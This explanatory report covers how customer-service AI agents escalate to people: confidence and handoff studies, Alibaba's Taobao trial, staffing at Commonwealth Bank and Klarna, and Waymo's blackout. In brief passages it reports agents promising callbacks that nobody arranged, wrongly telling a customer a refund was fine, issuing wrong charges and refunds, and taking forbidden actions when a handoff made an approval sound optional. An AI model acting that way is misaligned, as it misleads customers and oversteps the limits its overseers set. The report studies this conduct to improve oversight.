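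An agent that could recognise its own bad answers could hand those cases to a person before the customer relied on them. Rabanser and colleagues measured this ability as part of their work on reliability. The version published at a 2026 machine-learning conference covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It predates GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2.

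Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including changing bookings and issuing refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times and calculated twelve measures in four groups.

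| Group | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compare outcomes, actions and costs across the five runs | Low for every model in outcomes; smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Make tools fail with a probability of 20%, change data formats, reword the instructions | Most models coped with technical faults; many stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is and compare with the outcome | Confidence became more realistic, but did not always separate successes from failures |
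| Safety | Have another model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over two years, new models brought moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Sensitivity to wording matters because one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". The inconsistency is also likely to be worse in practice, because Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in the choice of words where they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the chips' arithmetic and the number of requests a server was handling at once.

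They left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of cases and the average harm is 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, its safety score is 0.99. A company with 10,000 cases a day would still have 200 broken rules a day.

### Handing over the least confident cases

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in 80% of the cases where its stated confidence is 80%. To score calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group cases by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. They also measure discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. They pair every success with every failure and count how often the success has the higher confidence.

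Suppose an agent would answer 80 of 100 customers correctly, and the deployer has enough staff to take 20 cases. The deployer hands over the 20 in which the agent is least confident, and the staff get all of them right. If the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, those 20 might include 15 of its 20 mistakes. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, they would include four mistakes on average, the same as a random sample.

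| | Informative confidence | Uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among the 20 cases handed over | 15 | 4 |
| Mistakes among the 80 cases the agent keeps | 5 | 16 |
| Error rate in the cases it keeps | 6.25% | 20% |
| Cases staff take that the agent would have got right | 5 | 16 |

An agent's coverage is the share of cases it keeps, and its risk is the error rate among those cases. If the agent's confidence is informative, handing over more cases lowers the risk, but each further handoff usually helps less. If the next 20 cases handed over contain three of the five remaining mistakes, coverage falls to 60% and risk to 3.3%. Those handoffs prevent three bad answers, compared with 15 for the first 20, and the deployer has to decide whether that is worth the staff time. If the agent's confidence is uninformative, the risk stays at about 20% however many cases it hands over.

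Good calibration alone is not enough to show the deployer which cases to hand over. An agent that gives a confidence of 80% in every one of the 100 cases is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't separate the 20 wrong answers from the rest. An agent that gives 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but its 20 lowest ratings identify all of them.

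The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use to measure overall predictability, can rank these two agents in the wrong order for a deployer. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The agent that always says 80% gets 0.84, and the one whose ratings reveal every mistake gets 0.81. A deployer choosing an agent for its ability to escalate should therefore look at discrimination separately, as the researchers also recommend.

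The results on that measure are mixed. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both sets of tasks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The improvement on τ-bench is mildly encouraging because that benchmark is closer to customer service, but 26 airline tasks are little evidence that an agent can be trusted with a bank's customers.

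The researchers asked for a confidence rating after the agent had finished. That works for a written answer, which the deployer can hold back, but it's too late if the agent has already cancelled a flight. For actions like that, the deployer needs a rating before the agent acts, and the study does not show how good that rating would be.

### Confidence during a fault

Even an agent that normally recognises its mistakes may miss them when its supplier has a problem. Suppose a fault doubles the agent's mistakes from 20 in 100 cases to 40. A rule that hands over the 20 least confident cases can catch at most half of them, leaving at least 20 mistakes among the 80 cases the agent keeps. A rule that hands over every case below a fixed level of confidence would send more cases to staff if the agent's confidence fell, and the increase would be a warning to the deployer.

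The ratings may not fall, however, because the agent produces them with the same servers and software as its answers. Because routing was sticky in August 2025, a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would probably have gone to the same wrong server. The token-selection bug could also have damaged the rating, since a model writes "90%" the same way it writes any other text. An answer and the agent's own check on it can therefore fail together, as two copies of a service can when they share a data centre.

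A deployer could instead run a case twice without carrying out any action, and hand it to a person if the two results disagree. This would double the cost and catch some faults that come and go between requests, but it would miss a fault that affects both runs in the same way. Regular test questions with known answers depend less on the agent's assessment of its own answers. They can reveal a large decline, but a retailer can't afford to run the enormous number needed to detect a small one, so it has to rely on its supplier to catch a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

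### Who should tell the customer

If an agent wrongly tells a customer that the deadline for a return has passed, the customer will probably believe it and have no reason to complain. Unlike a Claude user, they also have no button for reporting a bad answer to Anthropic. The companies therefore have to notify the customer. The supplier knows when the fault occurred and which model it affected, but generally doesn't know who the customer is. The deployer has the conversation and often an email address, but may not know about the fault.

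The earliest entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), from 9 September, names the affected models and dates. It came 35 days after the routing bug began and five days after Anthropic started to deploy the fix. Anthropic had been quicker to report an earlier fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, which lasted 56.5 hours according to Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Neither the September notice nor the postmortem explains how deployers can find the individual requests that went wrong.

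A retailer whose agent gave 10,000 answers through Anthropic's API between 5 and 28 August could expect about 80 to have come from the wrong servers. Writing to every customer would worry thousands of people needlessly. If Anthropic kept routing records, it could presumably send the retailer a list of the affected requests without reading any messages. The retailer could then check those conversations and write only to the customers it had misinformed.

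Without a list of affected requests, a deployer could start with the answers that harmed customers most, such as those that refused a refund or caused a missed deadline. It has reason to check because a tribunal may hold it liable for what its agent said, as one did with Air Canada. Its contract with the supplier could require prompt notice of any confirmed fall in quality, including the dates, the models and, where records exist, the affected requests.

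## Handing a customer to a person: Alibaba's field experiment

When an AI agent cannot finish a case, a member of staff usually takes over. Whether that helps depends on when the person steps in, how much has already gone wrong and what that person knows about the case. The most detailed evidence comes from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent answer some of Taobao's customers while workers supervised it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. One of the five researchers works for Alibaba.

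### How the trial worked

Taobao's support staff are remote gig workers who typically handle about three chats at a time. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with the agent and 345 to work without it. Neither group had the agent from 1 to 14 August, which gave the researchers a baseline. From 15 to 31 August, the agent gave the first answers in the first group's chats about standard problems that it could in principle settle alone. Such chats made up 5.8% of the 680,676 in the study. Alibaba labelled them in both groups, so the researchers could compare them with and without the agent.

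The agent used a large language model to identify the problem from the customer's order and past chats, ask questions and propose a solution. It followed the same standard procedures as the workers, which were decision trees of replies and actions for common situations. A worker was responsible for each chat and could take over at any time. Because workers could not watch everything, two algorithms also monitored the chats. One checked for frustration in the customer's wording, and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities. Both tracked the conversation rather than the agent's confidence in its answers. When either raised an alarm, the worker took over.

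This is a favourable setting for a handoff because every customer already had a worker attached to the chat. If a deployer instead transfers customers into a shared queue, they may also have to wait.

Wang and colleagues measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and how the customer rated the service from 1 to 5. Customers rated only 17% of chats. For each outcome, the researchers subtracted the change among workers without the agent from the change among workers with it. This removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of events, such as a sale, that affect everybody.

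| | Chats the agent could take | All other chats |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 15% shorter | 1.8% shorter |
| Repeat contact | No significant change | No significant change |
| Rating | 0.41 points lower | 0.09 points higher |

The other chats improved even though the agent took no part in them. Workers with access to the agent switched away from these chats less often, so they apparently had more attention to give them.

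Customers who dealt with the agent got faster service but liked it less. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent made no material difference to whether customers' problems were solved, which seems slightly too confident. They estimate that repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but when they grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

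### Three routes to a person

The researchers then matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers without the agent had handled from the start. The agent finished 35% of its chats alone, and the rest reached a worker in one of three ways.

| How the chat reached a worker | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
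| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| It never did | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | 0.86 lower |

Wang and colleagues give different figures for chat length, such as 40.8% longer after frustration, because they read the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages. That approximation works for small changes, but a coefficient of 0.408 means chats were 50% longer.

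Handoffs worked best when they happened only because the agent couldn't handle the request. A customer might begin with a payment question and then raise something the agent had no procedure for. The algorithm usually noticed this early, before the customer was very upset, and the worker had an ordinary problem to solve. The customer lost some time, but ratings and repeat contact were about the same as if a person had answered from the start.

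Rescue was much less successful after a frustration alarm. The alarm tended to come late. The study's averages imply about seven rounds of messages between the agent and the customer before an alarm, compared with about three before a technical transfer. Workers also seem to have tried less hard after an alarm, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical transfer. A language model that graded the transcripts found proactive help in 44% of the chats with frustrated customers and in more than 57% of the technical ones. Workers showed about the same empathy in both. The researchers suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the chats with frustrated customers could not be rescued.

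The drop in effort is modest and has other possible explanations. A worker has less left to offer a customer who has already rejected the standard solution. Pay may also play a part. Alibaba tied pay for ordinary chats partly to quality, but for chats that the agent could take, it paid only by the number handled, so workers had little financial reason to win back an angry customer. The same rule covered technical transfers, however, so pay can't explain the difference by itself.

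Workers who stepped in before any alarm did better. They typically joined after about four rounds, and the chat records suggest that they were responding to both technical problems and early irritation. Their customers came back less often than those whose chats set off the frustration alarm, and the gap of 9.2 percentage points is too large to put down to chance. Customers' ratings also fell by 0.4 points less when a worker stepped in early, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from 864 rated chats, and a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in nine.

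Chats that never reached a worker also got poor ratings, although these customers were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor ratings to the agent's style of communication. Because there were so many of these chats, they account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings across the matched sample, while chats with a frustration alarm account for less than a fifth. Even if every angry customer had been fully satisfied, most of the fall in ratings would have remained.

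### Angry customers are not a random sample

Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the overall results are good evidence about this agent. But it did not randomize how chats reached a person. The researchers instead matched chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. This matching does not account for anything that emerged later.

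Suppose 100 customers open with equally polite questions about a refund. Ten turn out not to qualify, get angry no matter who answers, and rate the chat 2, while the other 90 rate it 4. If the frustration alarm flags those ten, matching on the first message pairs them with ordinary chats, whose average rating is 3.8. The comparison then shows a fall of 1.8 points, even if neither the agent nor the worker did any harm.

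Some of the 0.93-point fall after a frustration alarm may therefore come from customers who would have been unhappy anyway. Workers also chose when to step in, and they may have picked the hardest chats or the ones they thought they could save. The low ratings for chats that the agent finished alone are harder to attribute to selection. Neither the algorithms nor the workers had detected a problem in those chats, so selection should have raised the agent's ratings.

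Alibaba could have measured the benefit of earlier transfers by immediately transferring a random half of the chats that showed the first signs of frustration and leaving the rest until the usual alarm. Instead, it gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer requests than one from 2024, but its deployer would still have to decide how much frustration should trigger a transfer.

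### Other trials

A newer agent did better on repeat contact. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day trial at the technology company T-Tech. The trial randomly assigned customers with questions about the company's referral programme to either the existing scripted bot or a new agent built on a language model, with about 17,600 conversations in each group. The new agent could look up records but not change them.

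| | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The difference in ratings could be chance. The share of cases closed without a human measures deflection, not problems solved. The new agent's advantage in repeat contact shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five. Customers asked for a person about as often as before, so the new agent apparently saved staff time mainly on cases that the old bot had passed on without being asked. The results do not contradict Alibaba's, because T-Tech compared its agent with an older bot and Alibaba compared its agent with people. The agent did not make the customers it served happier in either trial.

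Earlier research at Queensland University of Technology and Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi had found that telling customers late in a failed chatbot conversation that a human is available can make aggression more likely, according to QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* (2022). Human agents can still help after a failure, though. In the experiment behind *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* (2025), participants went through a simulated service failure, and human agents softened their negative reactions while a chatbot made them worse.

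Giving the human worker an AI assistant may not help much to rescue a failed chat either. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* introduces a randomised field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas on AI in online customer chats. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI assistance can speed up replies and improve customers' mood in some chats, but performs poorly when the customer has already had a service failure.

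### What the worker needs to know

*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automated checks, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket for a person to handle, or merely tells the customer that a person will be in touch. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page does not count. Agents sometimes promise callbacks that nobody has arranged, so a deployer should also check that a ticket exists.

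Transfers also differ in how much help the customer gets. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) contrasts a warm transfer, in which the agent stays to help the customer through the move, with a cold transfer, which sends the customer to the next channel without any context. Cold transfers are more common, and customers strongly dislike them.

An example in the appendix to the Alibaba study shows why a good handoff gives the worker context. A customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem with it. When a worker took over, the customer had to ask again where the money was and confirm the order number. The worker eventually found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

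| What to hand over | In this case |
|---|---|
| The original request, in the customer's words | Why did only 598 of the 653 come back? |
| What the agent did | It confirmed that a refund had gone through |
| What the agent promised | No further payment, but it said that nothing was wrong |
| The reason for the transfer | The customer did not accept the answer |
| The state needed to resume | The order number, the refund record and the missing 55 |

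*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes sending the human the chat history, the initial request, any partial results and the state of the task when the agent failed. The agent's software would add a readable summary of what the agent was trying to do and what triggered the transfer. The human should also see the customer's own words because the agent may have misunderstood them, and its summary would then repeat the mistake. In the refund case, a summary such as "customer asks whether refund was processed" would have led the worker to check the wrong thing.

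Promises and completed actions need separate entries, because a transcript doesn't make clear which actions are final and which are still outstanding. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, describe an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. A successor that starts again would pay the invoice twice, while one that sees the payment and closes the case would never send the receipt. Their method lists what is final and what remains to be done before the successor plans anything, and it closes an item only on evidence from the live system. But an independent audit recovered only 62 of 68 outstanding obligations to make lasting changes, so deployers should not assume that such a list is complete.

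A handoff can also mention a restriction but make it sound optional. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer notes that nobody has approved releasing a document. The handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. Sun and colleagues repaired a set of such handoffs by stating that the action must stop, which condition was missing, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the next agent chose a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. For a refund that needs a manager's consent, the note should therefore read "do not pay until the manager approves", not "manager's approval pending". This study and Deng and colleagues' study both tested handoffs between AI models, and people may read such notes differently.

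In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for work that people and agents share. A handoff includes a summary of each task, its status, the next action, any blockers and the rules that apply. The receiver must accept the handoff before the software reassigns the work. This could help when nobody reads a queue, because an unaccepted ticket stays with the sender and the software can raise an alarm. The protocol also distinguishes an agent that has declined to decide from one that has gone silent. It is still a draft, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it needs trials in real workplaces.

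### Has the worker understood?

A worker can accept a complete record without reading it. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue that delivering a record does not show that the recipient understands it. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce all pass a chat history or summary to staff, but Zhu and colleagues found no sign that any of them tests whether staff understand it. They propose that the people taking over should first explain what the work covers, apply what they know to it and identify any open questions. They concede that someone can repeat the main points correctly without understanding the whole, and they have not tried the idea with a real team.

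A full test would take too long for a worker with three chats open, but a short version might be practical. The worker could begin with one message that restates the problem and any promise the agent made, and asks the customer to correct mistakes. In the refund case, the worker could have written that the customer had paid 653, received 598 and wanted to know what had happened to the other 55. The deployer could also count how often customers make corrections, to see how well its handoffs give workers the information they need.

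## Who is left to answer: Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In Alibaba's trial, a worker joined every customer's chat. Companies usually introduce an agent partly to employ fewer such workers, and those who remain have to answer everybody when the agent stops. Two companies show how hard it is to decide how many to keep. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced job cuts after introducing a voice bot and withdrew the cuts a month later. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring while it built up its AI, then began recruiting people for customer service again.

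### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its enquiries line in June 2025. The bot asks callers what they want and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also verifies callers' identity and handles balance checks. MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable* reports the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. It tied 45 of them to the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

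The union's members said calls were in fact increasing. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job or leave with a payment.

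The bank publicly told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were therefore not redundant. That statement did not mention calls. The union reported a more specific admission, that management hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

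The bot could have reduced calls even while the total rose. Microsoft, which built the new customer-service platform with the bank, says the contact centre handles 50,000 phone calls a day. That is about 350,000 a week if weekends are as busy, so 2,000 fewer calls is a reduction of about 0.6%, and a 1% rise for any other reason would more than offset it. To measure the bot's effect, the bank needed to compare similar callers with and without it, but it published no such comparison. Without one, the rise in calls doesn't show that the bot increased them either, although Brunskill, in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*, attributes the claim that it did to ABC News.

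Even if the 2,000 calls were real, they were a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. They come to about nine calls per person per working day, which would fill a full-time job only if the calls were very long, and balance checks are short.

The bank made a much larger cut a year later. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work, many of them contractors at a call centre near Johannesburg. The bank replied that it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in six months, Brunskill reports. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* (2026) points out that contractors generally fall outside the Australian rules on consultation and redundancy. The union had used a formal dispute to test the bank's claim about 45 jobs, but the South African contractors probably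 had no comparable way to test the reasons for this cut.

According to Microsoft, about 84.6% of the enquiries that customers brought to the bank's self-service messaging in May 2026 were resolved there, without a move to another channel. People Matters reported this as nearly nine in ten customer conversations handled without a human. However, the original figure excludes phone calls, and Microsoft does not explain whether it counts an enquiry as resolved when the customer gave up or an employee helped by message. The figure may therefore have the same weakness as the deflection rate.

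Commonwealth Bank says in *How CommBank uses AI to protect customers & power innovation* that it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them other channels. Those channels help during an outage only if they have enough staff. In 2024 the bank's chief executive suggested that chatbots might be most useful during surges of enquiries, such as those during a mass fraud, according to Information Age. A bank that relies on an AI agent to handle surges can employ far fewer people, but it will be badly short of staff if the agent fails during one.

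### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats and, the company said, did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that they were as satisfied with the assistant as with people.

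Klarna could count conversations and repeat inquiries directly, but it got the figure of 700 by converting chats into jobs, and the $40 million improvement in profit it expected for 2024 was an estimate. The conversion is plausible. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would occupy about 2,600 people working 160 hours a month if each person handled one chat at a time. Seven hundred people would be enough if each handled nearly four at once, slightly more than Taobao's workers do.

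The shorter chats are harder to interpret, because a chat can also end quickly if the assistant stops without solving the problem. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited documentation and soon passed him to a person, though it did not invent answers. Fortune (2025) reports that he called it basically a filter in front of customer support.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised to invest in human support, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He offered this judgement without a measurement to compare with the 2024 satisfaction scores, and it doesn't show whether the assistant or the human service behind it had got worse.

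Klarna started with two new freelance agents in a trial that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, Fortune reports. Siemiatkowski hoped that such workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" that Klarna used through outsourcing companies, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna had therefore kept thousands of people answering customers throughout, and it planned to replace outsourced workers, not the assistant. Later that month he made clear that Klarna was not retreating from AI, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

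By early 2026 Klarna said its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The company's headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022 (Quartr, *Klarna Group (KLAR) Q4 2025 earnings summary*), but a count of employees would normally leave out outsourced agents. In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that buys products and handles returns through WhatsApp and iMessage (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). If that assistant stops working, customers may have purchases in progress as well as questions.

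The equivalent-agents figure is also a rough estimate of how many extra people Klarna would need if the assistant failed. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats in 2024, so a failure at that share would leave the remaining staff with three times their usual number.

### Two hours without the agent

Suppose customers contact a company 600 times an hour. Its AI agent resolves 450 of these contacts, and 30 employees handle the other 150. Each employee can handle six an hour, so together they can handle 180, which is 30 more than they receive. Then the agent stops, and all 600 contacts go to staff.

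The queue grows by 420 people an hour, or seven a minute. Staff answer 45 people every 15 minutes. The queue passes 45 within seven minutes, and new callers then wait more than 15 minutes, which is the limit in California's legislation on reaching a human. After two hours, 840 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait four hours and 40 minutes.

The agent then recovers and takes its usual share of new contacts. Staff again receive 150 new cases an hour, which leaves them time for 30 cases an hour from the backlog, so the queue takes 28 hours to clear. Even an outage as short as Zendesk's, at 42 to 52 minutes, would leave a backlog that takes 10 to 12 hours to clear. If the company had cut five of the 30 jobs because those people seemed idle, the remaining staff could handle only the 150 new cases an hour, and the backlog would never clear.

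Many customers will hang up before then. If 300 of the 840 do, the queue clears in 18 hours, but those customers' problems remain unsolved. If all 300 try again after the recovery, the agent resolves 225 cases at its usual resolution rate and the other 75 join the queue, which then takes about 20 hours to clear.

Call-backs don't reduce the work, because 840 cases at ten minutes each still take 140 hours of staff time. But they let customers get on with their day without losing their place in the queue, and the company can ring people with urgent problems first. It must also make sure that staff make the calls, or it will break its promise to hundreds of customers already affected by the outage.

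Once the agent recovers, it can shorten the backlog far more if it also takes cases from the queue. At its usual rate it would resolve 630 of the 840 cases, leaving 210 for staff, who would clear them in seven hours. This works only if the company can contact the people waiting and they are willing to try the agent again.

The arithmetic could overstate how fast the queue grows, because the cases the agent normally resolves are probably easier. If they take staff five minutes each instead of ten, the average case takes 6.25 minutes and the queue grows by 312 an hour instead of 420. It could also understate the growth, because the event that stops the agent may bring in extra requests, as a blackout in San Francisco did for the driverless-taxi company Waymo.

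### Paying for people who wait

To answer all 600 contacts without a queue, the company would need 100 employees, which is 70 more than it has and as many as it would need with no agent at all. Full standby therefore cancels the saving in staff. If an employee costs $30 an hour, the staffing cost per contact rises from $1.50 to $5, and customers, including those who never call, may pay for this through higher prices. This is a good argument against full standby, but a much smaller reserve also helps.

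| Arrangement | Waiting after two hours | Time to clear the queue | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual 30 employees | 840 | 28 hours | None |
| Ten more employees | 720 | 8 hours | $0.50 per contact |
| 40 people from other departments, after half an hour | 600 | About 3 hours | Training and delayed work |
| 70 more employees | 0 | None | $3.50 per contact |

Ten more employees barely shorten the queue during the outage, but they triple the spare capacity afterwards, from 30 an hour to 90. Keeping them on duty around the clock costs $216,000 in a 30-day month. If everybody stays in the queue, they save customers about 9,000 hours of waiting per outage. With one such outage a month, the company pays $24 for each hour saved, which seems defensible for a bank whose customers may be locked out of their accounts. With one a year, it pays $288, which few customers would want to help cover.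 Between outages, the ten could follow up with customers who left the AI agent without an answer, and drop that work when the phones get busy.

Cross-trained staff cost less because they have other jobs. The table is based on each of them handling only four cases an hour and staying until the queue is gone, which takes them from their own work for four to five hours. This reserve helps only if the company isn't already using it. According to the union, Commonwealth Bank was relying on overtime and team leaders for ordinary calls in mid-2025, so it would have had few people left to call on in an outage. As Sacra suggests, Klarna's flexible workers could log in when demand jumps, but people who choose their own hours may not be free then.

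A company can also reduce the service. If one contact in ten is urgent, such as a stolen card, the 30 employees can take all 60 urgent contacts an hour immediately and still handle 120 others. The company can ask everyone else to come back later and extend any deadline they miss. This needs almost no extra staff, but customers with less urgent problems have to wait and try again, and some of them will misjudge how urgent their problem is. The company also needs a way to sort callers without the agent. At Commonwealth Bank the voice bot does the sorting, so a simple keypad menu would have to replace it.

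All of these arrangements assume that staff can still do the agent's usual work. Commonwealth Bank says that automating simple queries frees its teams for complex ones, but this also gives them less practice at the simple ones. They may lose skill as a result, though neither Klarna's figures nor the bank's measure this. Alibaba's trial cannot settle the question either, because it was too short, and the agent's share of chats too small, for skills to fade. A company could find out by sending staff 5% of the cases the agent would normally resolve and measuring how long they take. In the staffing example, that is about 23 cases an hour. These would use most of the spare capacity of 30 unless staff stopped taking them when a queue formed.

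## Every vehicle asks for help at once: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

A company can estimate how many people will call if its agent stops, but it is harder to plan for an event that leaves the agent running and in need of far more help than usual. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent its remote staff more requests than they could answer promptly. Some cars stood at intersections until staff replied.

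### What the car does at a dark signal

A Waymo car drives itself but can request advice from a remote operator. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the operator sends the car a signal about the safest action but does not take over, and the car normally carries on. This is escalation without a handoff, because the software keeps control throughout.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from an operator before crossing, and it stays where it is until an operator handles the request. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's post about the blackout, describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. The precaution makes sense for one car because a short wait barely inconveniences the passenger, while crossing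 a busy intersection at the wrong moment could injure someone.

### The afternoon and evening

Waymo gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless passenger services. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The city's records appear in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also wrote on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments.

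| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start phoning its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and replies slow down |
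| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| Sunday | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. There were 829 cars in the area, so each made about two such stops on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports the stops as more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

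These figures do not give a failure rate. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams, while a car that waited half an hour for a reply and then crossed presumably counts among the 7,000 successes. Waymo has not published the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to the county transportation authority's account, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (SFCTA, 2026).

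In about 64 of the stops, someone had to come and move the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, but thinks this count is too low because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

### Why ordinary staffing was not enough

Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, at unrelated moments, and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer. About seven requests arrive per minute on average. Ten operators can answer 20 a minute, and only about four minutes in a year would have more than 20 requests. The company could reasonably conclude that ten operators are plenty.

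Then the power fails, and each moving car meets so many dark signals that it requests help three times an hour. Requests rise from 400 an hour to 2,400, twice what ten operators can handle. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars are driving and 400 are waiting. Each wait then lasts 20 minutes, and half the fleet is stopped in the road even though every car is following its rule correctly.

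The estimate of four bad minutes a year assumes that requests are independent, but a blackout gives all the cars the same reason to request help. To keep up, the company would need to double the number of operators or halve the number of requests.

In March Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars, KQED reports. Their actual workload during the blackout is unknown because that figure does not show how many were on duty. One city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, objected that some operators work in the Philippines. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had made no difference and that the company could add operators as demand rose. Jain is probably right about the location, since a queue this long would form wherever the operators sat, but any operators Waymo could add on 20 December were not enough.

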